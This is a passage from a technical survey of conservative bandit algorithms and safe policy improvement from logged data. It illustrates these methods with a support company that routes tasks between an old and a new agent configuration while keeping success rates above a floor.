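Garcelon and colleagues tested both changes on 70 random problems, each with ten options and a million rounds. The default was the fourth-best option, and the tolerated loss was 5%. They report results for the problem where their algorithm improved least on Conservative UCB. On that problem, the tighter estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new selection rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%.

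Another test used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people and versions of both algorithms for options described by numerical features. The revised algorithm had less than half the regret of the other. But the two have regret bounds of the same order, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

### Checking the floor less often

A manager may look at results once a week rather than after every task. Garcelon and colleagues adapt their algorithm to a floor that applies only at regular checkpoints. Before each trial, the router checks whether it could still reach the floor at the next checkpoint by using the default for all remaining tasks until then. It can therefore try the new tool before the default has built up enough budget to cover the possible loss.

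With a checkpoint every 1,000 tasks, the support company could send the first 50 tasks to the new tool. If the tool resolved none of them, the default would resolve 80% of the other 950, or 760 tasks, which is exactly the floor. The company would stop using a tool that resolves 40% of tasks after task 46 instead of task 920, with the same loss of about 18 resolved tasks. A tool that resolves 90% of tasks would handle every task, starting with the first, if its observed rate stayed near 90%.

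The drawback is the lack of protection between checkpoints. After 46 tasks with the bad tool, the total would be about half of the floor. Customers who write in on the first morning take the whole loss.

As the interval grows, the floor's contribution to the regret bound shrinks and can disappear. The operator has to know the interval, or at least its minimum length. If someone may check at any moment, the algorithm again has to satisfy the constraint after every task.

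### A floor for actual rewards

All these guarantees concern expected reward, but a company repaying a loan needs actual income. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the reward actually received to stay above the floor after every task, with certainty rather than with high probability.

The GenCB algorithm adds up all the reward received so far, counts the next trial as zero, and allows the trial if the total would still reach the floor. Any standard bandit algorithm can then choose which candidate to try. This safety check uses no confidence bounds, so good results immediately count toward allowing more trials.

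Suppose the default earned exactly 0.80 on every task. The first trial would again come on task 20. A success would then add 0.24 to the budget, and a failure would subtract 0.76. With a 90% tool, the router would need the default for about 26 tasks on average, compared with about 400 under Conservative UCB. Du and colleagues prove that the extra regret caused by the floor does not grow with the length of the run. In their simulations with 24 to 144 candidates, GenCB also had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB.

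This certainty depends on a default that never fails. Du and colleagues assume that the default gives a known constant reward, as a bank deposit does, and say that a reward within a known range also works if the lower end is above zero. The support company's old configuration gets no reward on the tasks it fails, so it meets neither condition.

GenCB also assumes that at least one candidate is better than the default, which is risky with unvetted tools. It uses the default only to rebuild the budget, so if the only candidate resolves 40% of tasks, GenCB will keep sending that candidate about one task in ten indefinitely, and the average will settle at the floor of 0.76. The operator can prevent this by also listing the old configuration among the regular options, so the bandit algorithm can learn to choose it.

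### When users only compare answers

Some systems have only users' choices between two answers, not scores. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) extend the loss budget to this case in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. A comparison shows how much better one option is than another, but not how good either is. They prove that if the usual safety check is applied unchanged, an algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the algorithm is given the default's exact value.

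They therefore score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, and count only the better of the two answers shown. Any pair that includes the default's answer is then safe. When the budget runs low, their algorithm shows the default's answer beside one from a promising candidate, so it keeps learning during these rounds. Comparing the default with itself would provide no information. In their simulations, the new algorithms stayed above the floor in every round, while the unconstrained versions fell below it early in nearly all settings. The guarantee does not cover the worse answer in each pair, although the user has to read that one too.

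### What each method must know about the default

These methods differ in what they require the operator to know about the old configuration. Wu and colleagues, and Garcelon and colleagues, note that their algorithms can also estimate its average reward during the run. The versions described here take the following as given:

| Method | What stays above the floor | Required knowledge of the default |
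|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB and BudgetFirst (Wu and colleagues) | Expected total after every task | Average reward μ0 |
| Budget-Exploration (Yang and colleagues) | Expected total after every task | μ0 and the gap Δ0 to the best option |
| LCBCE (Yang and colleagues) | Expected total after every task | μ0 |
| Revised algorithm (Garcelon and colleagues) | Expected total after every task or at checkpoints | Expected total so far; for checkpoints, also a minimum for its average reward |
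| GenCB (Du and colleagues) | Actual total after every task | A constant reward, or a range that excludes zero |
| Comparison-based algorithms (Deb and colleagues) | Total score of the better answer shown | Its chance of beating the best option, or limits on that chance |

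## Holding the floor for each kind of task and each step

All the budget rules so far protect a total over every task, so a gain in one category can hide a loss in another. Suppose the support company's old configuration resolves 80% of account questions and 80% of refunds, a more even split than the 82% and 62% used earlier. A new configuration resolves 85% of account questions but only 40% of refunds. Its overall rate is

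0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.805,

slightly above the old 0.80. Over 10,000 tasks, it resolves 450 more account questions and 400 fewer refunds. Conservative UCB would eventually send it every task, and half of the refund customers who used to get help would no longer get it. The floor permits even worse. A configuration that resolved no refunds at all would still average 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, just above 0.76.

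A router that is given each task's category can outperform either configuration alone. Sending account questions to the new configuration and refunds to the old one raises the average to 0.845. To find this assignment, the router needs estimates that depend on the task.

### Estimates that depend on the task

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the loss budget to such estimates. In its model, d numbers, called features, describe each pairing of an option and a task. The option's expected reward on that task is a weighted sum of these features. The weights, θ*, are unknown but the same for all options and tasks.

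The simplest version for the support company has four features, one for each pair of configuration and category. The feature for the current pair is 1 and the others are 0, so the weights are the four success rates: 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.40. Richer features, such as the length or language of a message, let results on one kind of task improve the estimates for another.

The algorithm, Conservative Linear UCB (CLUCB), fits the weights to the results of earlier trials by least squares. It then builds a confidence set around this estimate, a region that contains the true weights throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The region is wider where there is less data. For example, after 90 account questions and 10 refunds, it is about three times as wide for refunds as for account questions.

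CLUCB then works like Conservative UCB, but it uses the confidence set instead of separate bounds. It proposes the option with the highest reward under any weights in the set. It then checks the budget using the weights in the set that give the lowest total reward over all trials, including the proposed one. Kazerouni and colleagues assume at first that the operator knows the default's rewards.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every task and regret over T tasks is at most of order

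d√T log T + d²Δh/(αrl(αrl + Δl)),

leaving out logarithmic factors in the second term. Here rl is the baseline's lowest expected reward on any task, and Δl and Δh are the smallest and largest gaps between the best option and the baseline. The first term is the regret of the same algorithm without a floor. The second, the price of the floor, does not grow with the number of tasks. It is hard to use for planning, though. With the example's four features, the proven limit on the number of default tasks is above one million.

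The simulation of CLUCB had 100 options with four features each, and the default was the tenth best. Over the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many rounds, especially when the tolerated loss was small. CLUCB's regret per round stayed level at first and then approached that of the unconstrained algorithm.

The simulated rewards were exactly linear in the features, as the proof requires. The guarantee can fail if the features are poorly chosen. Suppose one feature marks the new configuration and another marks refunds, but none marks refunds handled by the new configuration. If one configuration actually resolves 80% of refunds and the other 40%, a model fitted to equally many tasks from each would predict about 60% for both.

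### Why refunds remain unprotected

Even with the right features, CLUCB's constraint sums performance across all tasks. Once there is enough evidence that the new configuration does well on account questions, each one it handles adds 0.85 − 0.76 = 0.09 to the budget. Each refund it handles subtracts 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36. Nine account questions arrive for every refund, so they add 0.81 for each 0.36 subtracted, and the budget never forces refunds back to the old configuration.

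CLUCB would still move them back eventually, because it also tries to minimise regret. But the account questions could create enough slack for all 46 trials needed to rule out a success rate of 40%, and those trials could fall on 46 refunds in a row.

An operator can prevent this by keeping a separate budget for each category, so that only refunds handled by the default add to the budget for experiments on refunds. The earlier calculations then apply, with time counted in refunds instead of tasks. The first trial comes on the 20th refund, around task 200. A configuration that resolves 90% of refunds takes over all of them around task 5,500 instead of task 550. One that resolves 40% drops out around task 9,200.

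Separate budgets delay trials most in rare categories. In a category that receives one task in a thousand, the first trial would come around task 20,000. The operator also has to divide the permitted error probability δ among the categories, which widens every confidence bound a little. A separate budget protects only the categories that the operator defined. Refunds in foreign currencies, for example, could fail without pulling the refund total below its floor.

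### A floor under every decision

Khezeli and Bitar introduced a stricter floor for linear bandits, which each choice must meet. Because this floor applies from the first experiment, the operator needs prior knowledge. The method requires a continuous range of options, a baseline with a known minimum reward, a floor below that minimum, and an upper limit S on the size of the weights θ*.

The first experiment is then a mixture of 1 − ρ parts baseline and ρ parts of a randomly chosen option. Because the weights have limited size, the random part can do only limited damage, and a small enough ρ keeps the mixture above the floor whatever the true weights are. In the version by Moradipari and colleagues, the limit is

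ρ = αrl/(S + rh),

where rl and rh are the baseline's lowest and highest expected rewards. With α = 0.05, a constant baseline reward of 0.80 and S = 1, this permits 2.2% of something new. Khezeli and Bitar's simulation had a more generous floor, 20% below the baseline, and their formula allowed 22%.

Each mixture gives some information about the weights. As the confidence set shrinks, more options have a lower bound above the floor, and the algorithm can move further from the baseline. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm uses the option that looks best once that option's lower bound is above the floor and the data cover every direction well enough. Until then, it keeps exploring close to an option it can already show is safe.

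In 250 simulated runs, this algorithm kept every choice above the floor, whereas CLUCB made some early choices below it. Staying above the floor made regret grow faster at the start. The proven bound on long-run regret is of order √T log T, close to the best possible without a floor. Moradipari and colleagues reduced the proven bound on the number of baseline-like choices from order √T to order log T, but their bound contains the factor 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerated loss α multiplies it by about 16.

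A router cannot blend two complete configurations in one answer, but it can choose between them at random. If it sends each refund to the new configuration with probability 5%, the expected reward before the choice is at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, even if the new configuration resolves nothing. This bound is an average over the random choice, so it doesn't protect the customers who are sent to the new configuration. Khezeli and Bitar's constraint applies to the option chosen, so random routing would meet it only if the permitted error probability were at least 5% for every task.

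### Sharing data between categories

When each category has a separate floor, the learner may have only a few tasks to learn from in each one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) enforces a floor for every category in every round while also learning across categories. Each category's weights are a different combination of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than the number of features d or the number of categories T. The method's regret over N rounds is of order √(rNT), compared with dT√N if each category is learned separately.

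The algorithm first runs the baseline with a little random variation for √N rounds, which is 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. It uses these data to estimate the shared patterns and how each category combines them. It then runs in a few long phases, using the option that looks best in each category and updating its estimates at the end of each phase. Unlike the algorithms of Khezeli and Bitar and of Moradipari and colleagues, it does not check each option against the floor after the first phase. Safety depends on collecting enough data, and the amount required depends on properties of the unknown weights.

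Lin and Moothedath report no violations on synthetic data or on MovieLens film ratings. On the synthetic data, two unconstrained methods had lower regret but many violations. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm, run separately for each category, also had no violations but had higher regret.

These tests were easy in two respects. The noise in the rewards had a variance of one millionth, while a reward of 0 or 1 with an 80% success rate has a variance of 0.16. All the categories in the film test had identical weights, so the test could not measure what happens when a tool suits one category and fails in another. The proof also assumes normally distributed features, an assumption Lin and Moothedath call restrictive after the first phase.

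### Rewards that are not linear

An agent's chance of resolving a request rarely depends linearly on the features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) therefore lets any suitable regression model, such as a neural network, predict the result. It counts costs instead of rewards and requires the total cost to stay below 1 + α times the baseline's. This changes the meaning of α. The support company's baseline fails on 20% of tasks, so α = 0.05 permits a failure rate of 21%, or a success rate of 79%. Applied to rewards, the same α would permit a success rate of 76%.

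Confidence sets are hard to construct for neural networks, so the algorithms explore by chance. Among K options, each one other than the predicted best gets the probability

1/(K + γ × gap),

where the gap is the difference in predicted cost from the best option and γ grows as trials accumulate. The predicted best option gets the remaining probability. With two options and γ = 100, an option whose predicted cost is 0.45 higher gets about 2% of the draws, and one whose predicted cost is 0.01 higher gets a third.

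The first algorithm, C-SquareCB, uses the drawn option only if the predicted costs of all trials, the known costs of the default tasks and an allowance for prediction error add up to no more than the limit. With a neural network, its regret is of order √(KT log T), plus a term of order K log T for the floor. That second term grows faster when α is small. In the regret bound for a second algorithm, C-FastCB, the total cost of the best policy replaces T under the square root, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is much lower when the best policy seldom fails.

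With the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, the allowance is so large that the support company would need about 3,700 default tasks before its second trial, because each default task adds only 0.01 to the budget.

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets, treating each class as an option. Both had lower regret than CLUCB on every dataset over 5,000 rounds, and both met the constraint, while versions without the safety check violated it. The default in these tests always chose the same class, so it was often wrong and left far more room for experiments than a support system with an 80% success rate would. The tests also used simpler networks than the proof, which averages several randomly perturbed copies of the network. The constraint still applies to the total over all tasks, and Deb and colleagues leave a floor for each decision to future work.

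### Tasks of many steps

An agent that handles a refund may look up the order, check the rules, make the payment and write to the customer. A step that looks harmless can still lead to a situation that is hard to repair. If a new tool cancels the wrong order, the default configuration may be unable to fix the mistake even if it takes over immediately. Switching to the default at that point adds less to the budget than using it from the start would have, and may add nothing.

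Reinforcement learning models such tasks as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines what a performance floor could mean in this setting.

The most natural requirement is that, after every step, the algorithm's total actual reward is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have collected. As with single tasks, bad luck can make even the best possible policy violate this requirement. A margin for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the requirement would become looser over time.

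Averaging over all possible runs removes the effect of luck, but the algorithm's choices depend on past results and only one run takes place, so there are not enough data to estimate that average accurately. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards also fails, because a policy may take a long time to reach its long-run average and may do badly until then.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of policies the algorithm has used as fixed. They compare the expected total reward of this sequence, starting from the original state, with the baseline's expected total over the same number of steps. With high probability, the sequence's expected total must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's after every step.

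To check this, their algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the environment. It finds a promising policy, calculates its reward under the least favourable of these models, and subtracts an allowance for starting in a bad state. Since a policy runs for many steps before the next check, the algorithm also limits how long each policy may run. If the budget could not cover the worst case, the algorithm runs the baseline instead.

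The regret is of order √T over T steps, with or without the floor. But the algorithm may have to run the baseline for up to order √T steps, while CLUCB runs it for only a fixed number. In a simulated stock-control problem with 70,000 steps, the algorithm always met the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it in many of the early steps.

The proof also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. It therefore doesn't cover permanent damage, such as deleting a customer's records, and the risk of such damage is a main reason for caution with an unvetted tool. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary.

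The problem is easier when the work consists of separate episodes of fixed length that all begin in the same state, as support tickets might if no ticket affects the next. Each ticket then counts as one trial, and the number of tickets the baseline must handle grows only logarithmically. The floor again applies to the total over all tickets, so good results on some tickets can offset bad results on others.

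*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the floor to every episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in each episode must have an expected reward above a threshold set κ below the baseline's value. The paper's algorithm, StepMix, cannot use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a worse one, so it mixes policies. At each step, it follows the promising new policy with some probability and the baseline otherwise, choosing the probability so that a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward stays above the threshold.

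Experiments in a long task must be rare at first. Suppose a ticket has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step has a 5% chance of being an experiment, about 40% of tickets contain at least one. Any experiment could be a wrong step, so limiting the loss to 5% of tickets requires lowering that chance to about 0.5% per step.

Li and colleagues prove that StepMix has the same order of regret as an unconstrained algorithm, plus a term for the floor that does not grow as a power of the number of episodes. This term is 1 + Δ0/κ times the corresponding minimum that Yang and colleagues proved for a floor on the total, where Δ0 is the gap between the best policy and the baseline and κ is the tolerated loss. With a gap of 0.10, the factor is 3.5 for a tolerated loss of 0.04 and 13.5 for a tolerated loss of 0.008.

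The guarantee covers only the expected reward of each episode, so individual episodes can still fail completely. Both papers also assume a finite number of states, and their bounds grow with that number. An agent that reads and writes free text has far too many states for these bounds to be useful without drastic simplification.

A separate budget for each category is the most direct way to protect refunds when a router chooses between two complete configurations, because it doesn't require blended options or a model that links the categories.

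| Method | What stays above the floor | Period | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUCB (Kazerouni and colleagues) | Expected total over all tasks | After every task | Linear rewards; known baseline rewards |
| Separate budgets | Expected total in each category | After every task in it | Categories defined in advance; known baseline rate in each |
| Khezeli and Bitar; Moradipari and colleagues | Expected reward of each choice | Every decision | Linear rewards of limited size; options that can be mixed |
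| Lin and Moothedath | Expected reward in each category | Every round | Linear rewards with shared patterns; normally distributed features |
| Deb and colleagues | Expected total, stated as a limit on cost | After every task | A regression model that can represent the true costs; known baseline costs |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Expected total of the policies used | After every step | Limited number of states; no permanent damage; known baseline performance |
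| StepMix (Li and colleagues) | Expected reward of each episode | Every episode | Limited number of states; same starting state; a safe baseline policy |

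## Improving the choice of tools from logged data alone

All the methods so far learn about a tool by sending it live tasks, so some customers get worse service while the router learns. The company's log may already hold part of the answer. Suppose the router has spread 1,000 refunds over four tools at random, with fixed probabilities:

| Tool | Probability under the baseline | Refunds handled | Refunds resolved |
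|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 600 | 468 (78%) |
| B | 0.32 | 320 | 272 (85%) |
| C | 0.05 | 50 | 46 (92%) |
| D | 0.03 | 30 | 15 (50%) |

The four tools together resolved 801 refunds, or about 80%. B and C look better than A, which handles most of the refunds. The company would like to shift refunds to B and C without running an experiment, but it has to decide how much to trust the 50 records of C.

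Safe policy improvement turns this into a formal goal. Let ρ(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and let π_b be the baseline, which also produced the log. From the log, the method has to compute a policy π for which

P(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As before, ζ is the loss the operator accepts, 0.04 in the running example, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger loss. A method that always returns the baseline meets this definition, so a method is useful in practice only to the extent that it also improves on the baseline. Most of the methods below assume that the operator knows the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose each tool, but many operators do not know them.

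### Reweighting the logged outcomes

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. One method is to fit a model that predicts each tool's reward on each task, then average its predictions over the new policy's choices. The estimate is biased if the model is wrong, and *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) notes that such models are often substantially wrong on real data.

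The main alternative, inverse propensity scoring, needs no model of the rewards. It multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded choice:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π(a_i | x_i)/π_b(a_i | x_i)] r_i,

where x_i is the task, a_i the tool and r_i the reward in record i. To evaluate a policy that sends every refund to B, each of B's records gets a weight of 1/0.32 = 3.125, and all other records get zero. The estimate is 272 × 3.125/1,000 = 0.85. For a policy that sends everything to C, the weights are 20 and the estimate is 0.92, but it rests on 50 records that each count twenty times.

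Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete procedure on this estimate. The operator chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It sets aside four fifths of the log for a final test and searches the remaining fifth for one promising policy.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance from the test records.
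3. It returns the policy if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Splitting the log keeps the error probability at δ. If the algorithm tested two policies on the whole log and returned whichever passed, the probability of approving a bad one could reach 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two policies.

Suppose the rates in the table also hold in the 800 refunds the company reserves for the test. With a normal approximation, the 95% lower bound is about 0.77 for sending every refund to B and 0.68 for sending every refund to C. If the floor is 0.76, B passes but C fails despite its higher estimate, because its large weights make that estimate noisy. The company would need about 2,100 test refunds to show that B beats the old 80%.

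Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality makes no further assumptions about the distribution of the weighted rewards, but it needs the most data. A t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the records to see how much the estimate varies, need less data but can exceed the stated error probability. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the concentration inequality produced an improved policy from 900 recorded runs, or from 400 when the search used cross-validation to limit how far the new policy could move from the old one. The allowed error rate was 5%, and the actual rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero in both a grid problem and a simulation based on a large company's marketing data.

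In all these experiments, the required minimum was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the guarantee applies to that estimate. If the estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still perform worse than the system it replaces.

Repeating the procedure as new records arrive increases the overall risk of approving a bad policy. The original paper gave an upper bound of 2δ on the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. For a company that reruns the procedure every month at δ = 0.05, the procedure therefore guarantees only that this probability is at most 60% over a year.

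Reweighting also works poorly for tasks with many steps, because the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. If the baseline takes the new policy's action half the time at each of ten steps, only one ticket in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and that ticket gets a weight of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that such methods need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

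### Copying the baseline where records are few

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, avoids these weights. It counts the records for each pair of situation and tool. A pair with fewer records than a threshold, N∧, keeps its baseline probability. In each situation, the remaining probability goes to the tool with the highest estimated reward among those with at least N∧ records.

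With N∧ = 100, the company's refunds give the following result. The table adds a new tool, E, that has never handled a task.

| Tool | Records | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 320 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| C | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated success rate | | 0.801 | 0.843 | 0.854 |

C, D and E are below the threshold, so SPIBB copies their probabilities. It can divide the remaining 0.92 between A and B, and gives it all to B. C may well be the best tool, but 50 records aren't enough for SPIBB to raise its probability.

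SPIBB also keeps sending 3% of refunds to D, which resolved only half of them. The relaxed version treats the baseline probability of a rarely used tool as an upper limit, so it can drop D. Laroche and colleagues could not prove that this version is safe, but in most of their experiments it was safer and better than the strict one.

When a task has several steps, a tool's estimated reward must include the rewards from later steps. In this case, SPIBB uses the log to build a model of how each action changes the situation. It then alternates between evaluating the current policy in this model and improving the policy under the same copying rule.

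### The number of records behind the guarantee

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strict version loses at most

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − G.

Here |X| is the number of situations, |A| the number of tools and Vmax the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later steps and is zero if a task ends after one choice. G is the new policy's improvement as predicted by the model estimated from the log. If G is larger than the first term, the formula guarantees a gain.

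Consider a router with 20 situations and 5 tools, one choice per task, Vmax = 1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then ln(2 × 20 × 5 × 2^20/0.05), or about 22.2. To bring the first term down to 0.1, the operator needs

N∧ = 32 × 22.2/0.1² ≈ 71,000

records for every pair that is to be open to change. For all 100 pairs, that is 7.1 million records. At the threshold of 100 used above, the first term would be 2.7, although no policy can lose more than 1. The theorem would guarantee nothing.

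Much of this requirement is unnecessary in a one-choice task. The factor 2^|X| contributes 13.9 of the 22.2 and covers errors in estimating which situation follows which action. The proof includes this factor because the result must hold for any environment with that many situations, even one where every action can lead to any situation.

### Small thresholds in experiments

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20 in their experiments. One environment was a 25-square grid where an agent moves to a goal and sometimes slips sideways or backwards. At this environment's discount factor of 0.95, the formula would require about 33 million records per pair to bring the first term to 0.1. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6.

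The SPIBB experiments used 100,000 generated datasets and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the log improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two records of them, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. SPIBB copied the baseline for these rarely tried actions. Its worst results stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight losses when the strict version used a low threshold on datasets of ten runs. With the threshold N∧ set to 20, it was safe throughout and still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

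A second set of experiments used randomly generated environments with 50 situations. When the baseline was very good, SPIBB was the only method whose worst 1% of results remained safe. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and other methods improved faster. The first result is the relevant one for a company with a well-tuned router.

The copying rule removes the most common cause of failure even with a threshold far below the one in the theorem. But an operator who uses N∧ = 20 is relying on small simulations, not on the proof. In the refund example, that threshold would send every refund to C based on 50 records. By Hoeffding's inequality, those records are consistent with a true success rate as low as 73%, which is below the floor.

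### Getting more from the same log

The fixed threshold treats 99 records like none and 100 like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for each situation:

Σ_a e(x, a) |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε.

The error term e(x, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a change involving a rarely used tool uses more of the budget. Moving a refund from A to C uses about 1.9 times as much as moving it from A to B. The policy can still shift some refunds to C, whereas SPIBB would allow no increase.

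For one-choice tasks, the new policy loses at most ε if it looks at least as good as the baseline in every situation. In the router with 20 situations and 5 tools, an operator with 1,000 records each of two tools and a budget of 0.1 could move 39% of a situation's tasks from one tool to the other. The soft version had better average performance and safety than SPIBB in experiments on a grid and a navigation task. Its more general guarantee for multi-step tasks requires that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along the baseline's path. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reports that this assumption rarely holds.

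Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change the baseline only at "decision points". These are situations in which some tool has at least N∧ records and an estimated reward no lower than the baseline's. Everywhere else, the new policy defers to the old one. The guarantee does not require knowing the baseline's probabilities. For refunds, only B qualifies at N∧ = 100, so B would handle all of them. The loss is at most

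(Vmax/(1 − γ)) √(ln(C/δ)/N∧),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. Pairs that the baseline hardly ever uses don't weaken this bound, however many there are.

The method suits a system that is mostly right but repeats the same mistake in a few situations. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested that was estimated to do better than the doctors, although that estimate came from off-policy evaluation. A person can also review the short list of proposed changes before anything goes live.

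Wienhöft and colleagues improved the proof behind SPIBB without changing the algorithm. They replace a step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps, which are easier to estimate reliably. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations rather than in proportion to it. A second bound reduces this requirement further by directly using the probability distribution of a two-outcome estimate. Because the chain exists only in the proof, operators can use the new bounds without changing their software.

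For the router with 20 situations and 5 tools, the bounds lead to very different requirements:

| Bound | Records per pair for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | 71,000 |
| First new bound (Wienhöft and colleagues) | 45,700 |
| Second new bound (Wienhöft and colleagues) | 33,000 |
| Soft version, moving all tasks from one tool to another (Nadjahi and colleagues) | 6,600 |
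| Decision points (Sharma and colleagues) | at most 760 |

An ordinary support system could log enough records to meet the last figure. The figure is low because the proof compares each tool's recorded results directly with the baseline's, without reconstructing how situations follow each other. It stays low only when tasks are short. With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps, the same margin would require 400 times as many records, or about 300,000 per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds require more than 10 million records per pair in a problem with 100 situations and the same discount factor.

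When thresholds were set to give the same guarantee under the old and new bounds, SPIBB with the tightest bound needed about half as much data as before to start improving on the baseline in the grid problem.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the number of records needed by pooling them. If the operator knows that two pairs share the same outcome probabilities, the records of both count towards each pair's threshold. For example, two tools that call the same payment service might share its failure rate. A separate step, which needs no records, removes any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's guaranteed result.

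Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in the grid problem and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The removal step cut it by up to a factor of 100 in some environments and had no effect in others. In three environments, some of the worst runs with pooling fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB, because one wrong estimate affected every pair that shared it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect and kept most of the reduction in data.

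### A new tool has no records

None of these refinements helps with tool E. SPIBB copies E's baseline probability of zero, and the relaxed version cannot exceed it. In the soft version, the error term grows without limit as the number of records approaches zero, so no finite budget allows E even one task. E cannot become a decision point, and Engelen and colleagues disable actions that have no data. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) look for the best policy that the data support, without tying it to the baseline, but they too value a poorly recorded choice at zero, the lowest possible reward.

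A more basic problem is that reweighting is unbiased only if the log has support for every choice the new policy might make. For a policy that sends all refunds to E, every record gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is 0 however many refunds the log holds. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that reweighting leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would earn from unsupported choices.

With rewards between 0 and 1, this mistake errs on the side of caution, because the estimate is too low and the test of Thomas and colleagues rejects the new tool. But if the company scores a failed refund as −1 and a resolved one as 0, the same missing records make E look perfect. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a case with rewards between −1 and 0 where a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's choices are outside the support, a learning algorithm may choose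 the bad one even with unlimited data. An operator who measures costs or penalties therefore has to exclude unsupported choices explicitly.

An old tool can also lack support. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) points out that the set of unsupported choices may differ between contexts. For example, a tool that has handled thousands of account questions may have no records on refunds.

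The gap in the logs is even wider when tools share a model's context, because we must then evaluate the whole new configuration, which has no records on any kind of task.

The log can still limit the damage that a new tool could do. Suppose the old configuration resolves 80% of account questions and 80% of refunds, and a separate router sends some refunds to E without affecting the rest. In the worst case, E resolves nothing. If it handles half of the refunds, the overall average is

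0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.76,

which is exactly the floor. If refunds have their own floor, E may handle at most 5% of them. Sachdeva and colleagues use a similar idea when they restrict the search to policies with limited exposure to unsupported choices, and in their experiments this was a particularly effective way to learn from incomplete logs. For a new tool, however, such a limit only shows that a trial would be affordable. It gives no reason to expect that E is any good.

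Evidence about E has to come from live trials, from running old tasks again with the new tool, or from an assumption that E resembles tools already in the log. Once a trial has produced enough records, the offline methods work for E too. SPIBB copies the baseline only for pairs with fewer records than the threshold, so it can then give E some or all of the probability that A and B share, even though the original baseline never used E. If 5% of refunds go to E, collecting 760 records takes about 15,200 refunds.

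The proof for SPIBB assumes that the baseline produced the log, which is no longer true after such a trial. Laroche and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by collecting data with random actions while keeping the original baseline as the fallback. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was not completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and datasets of up to 20 runs.

### Guessing from similar tools

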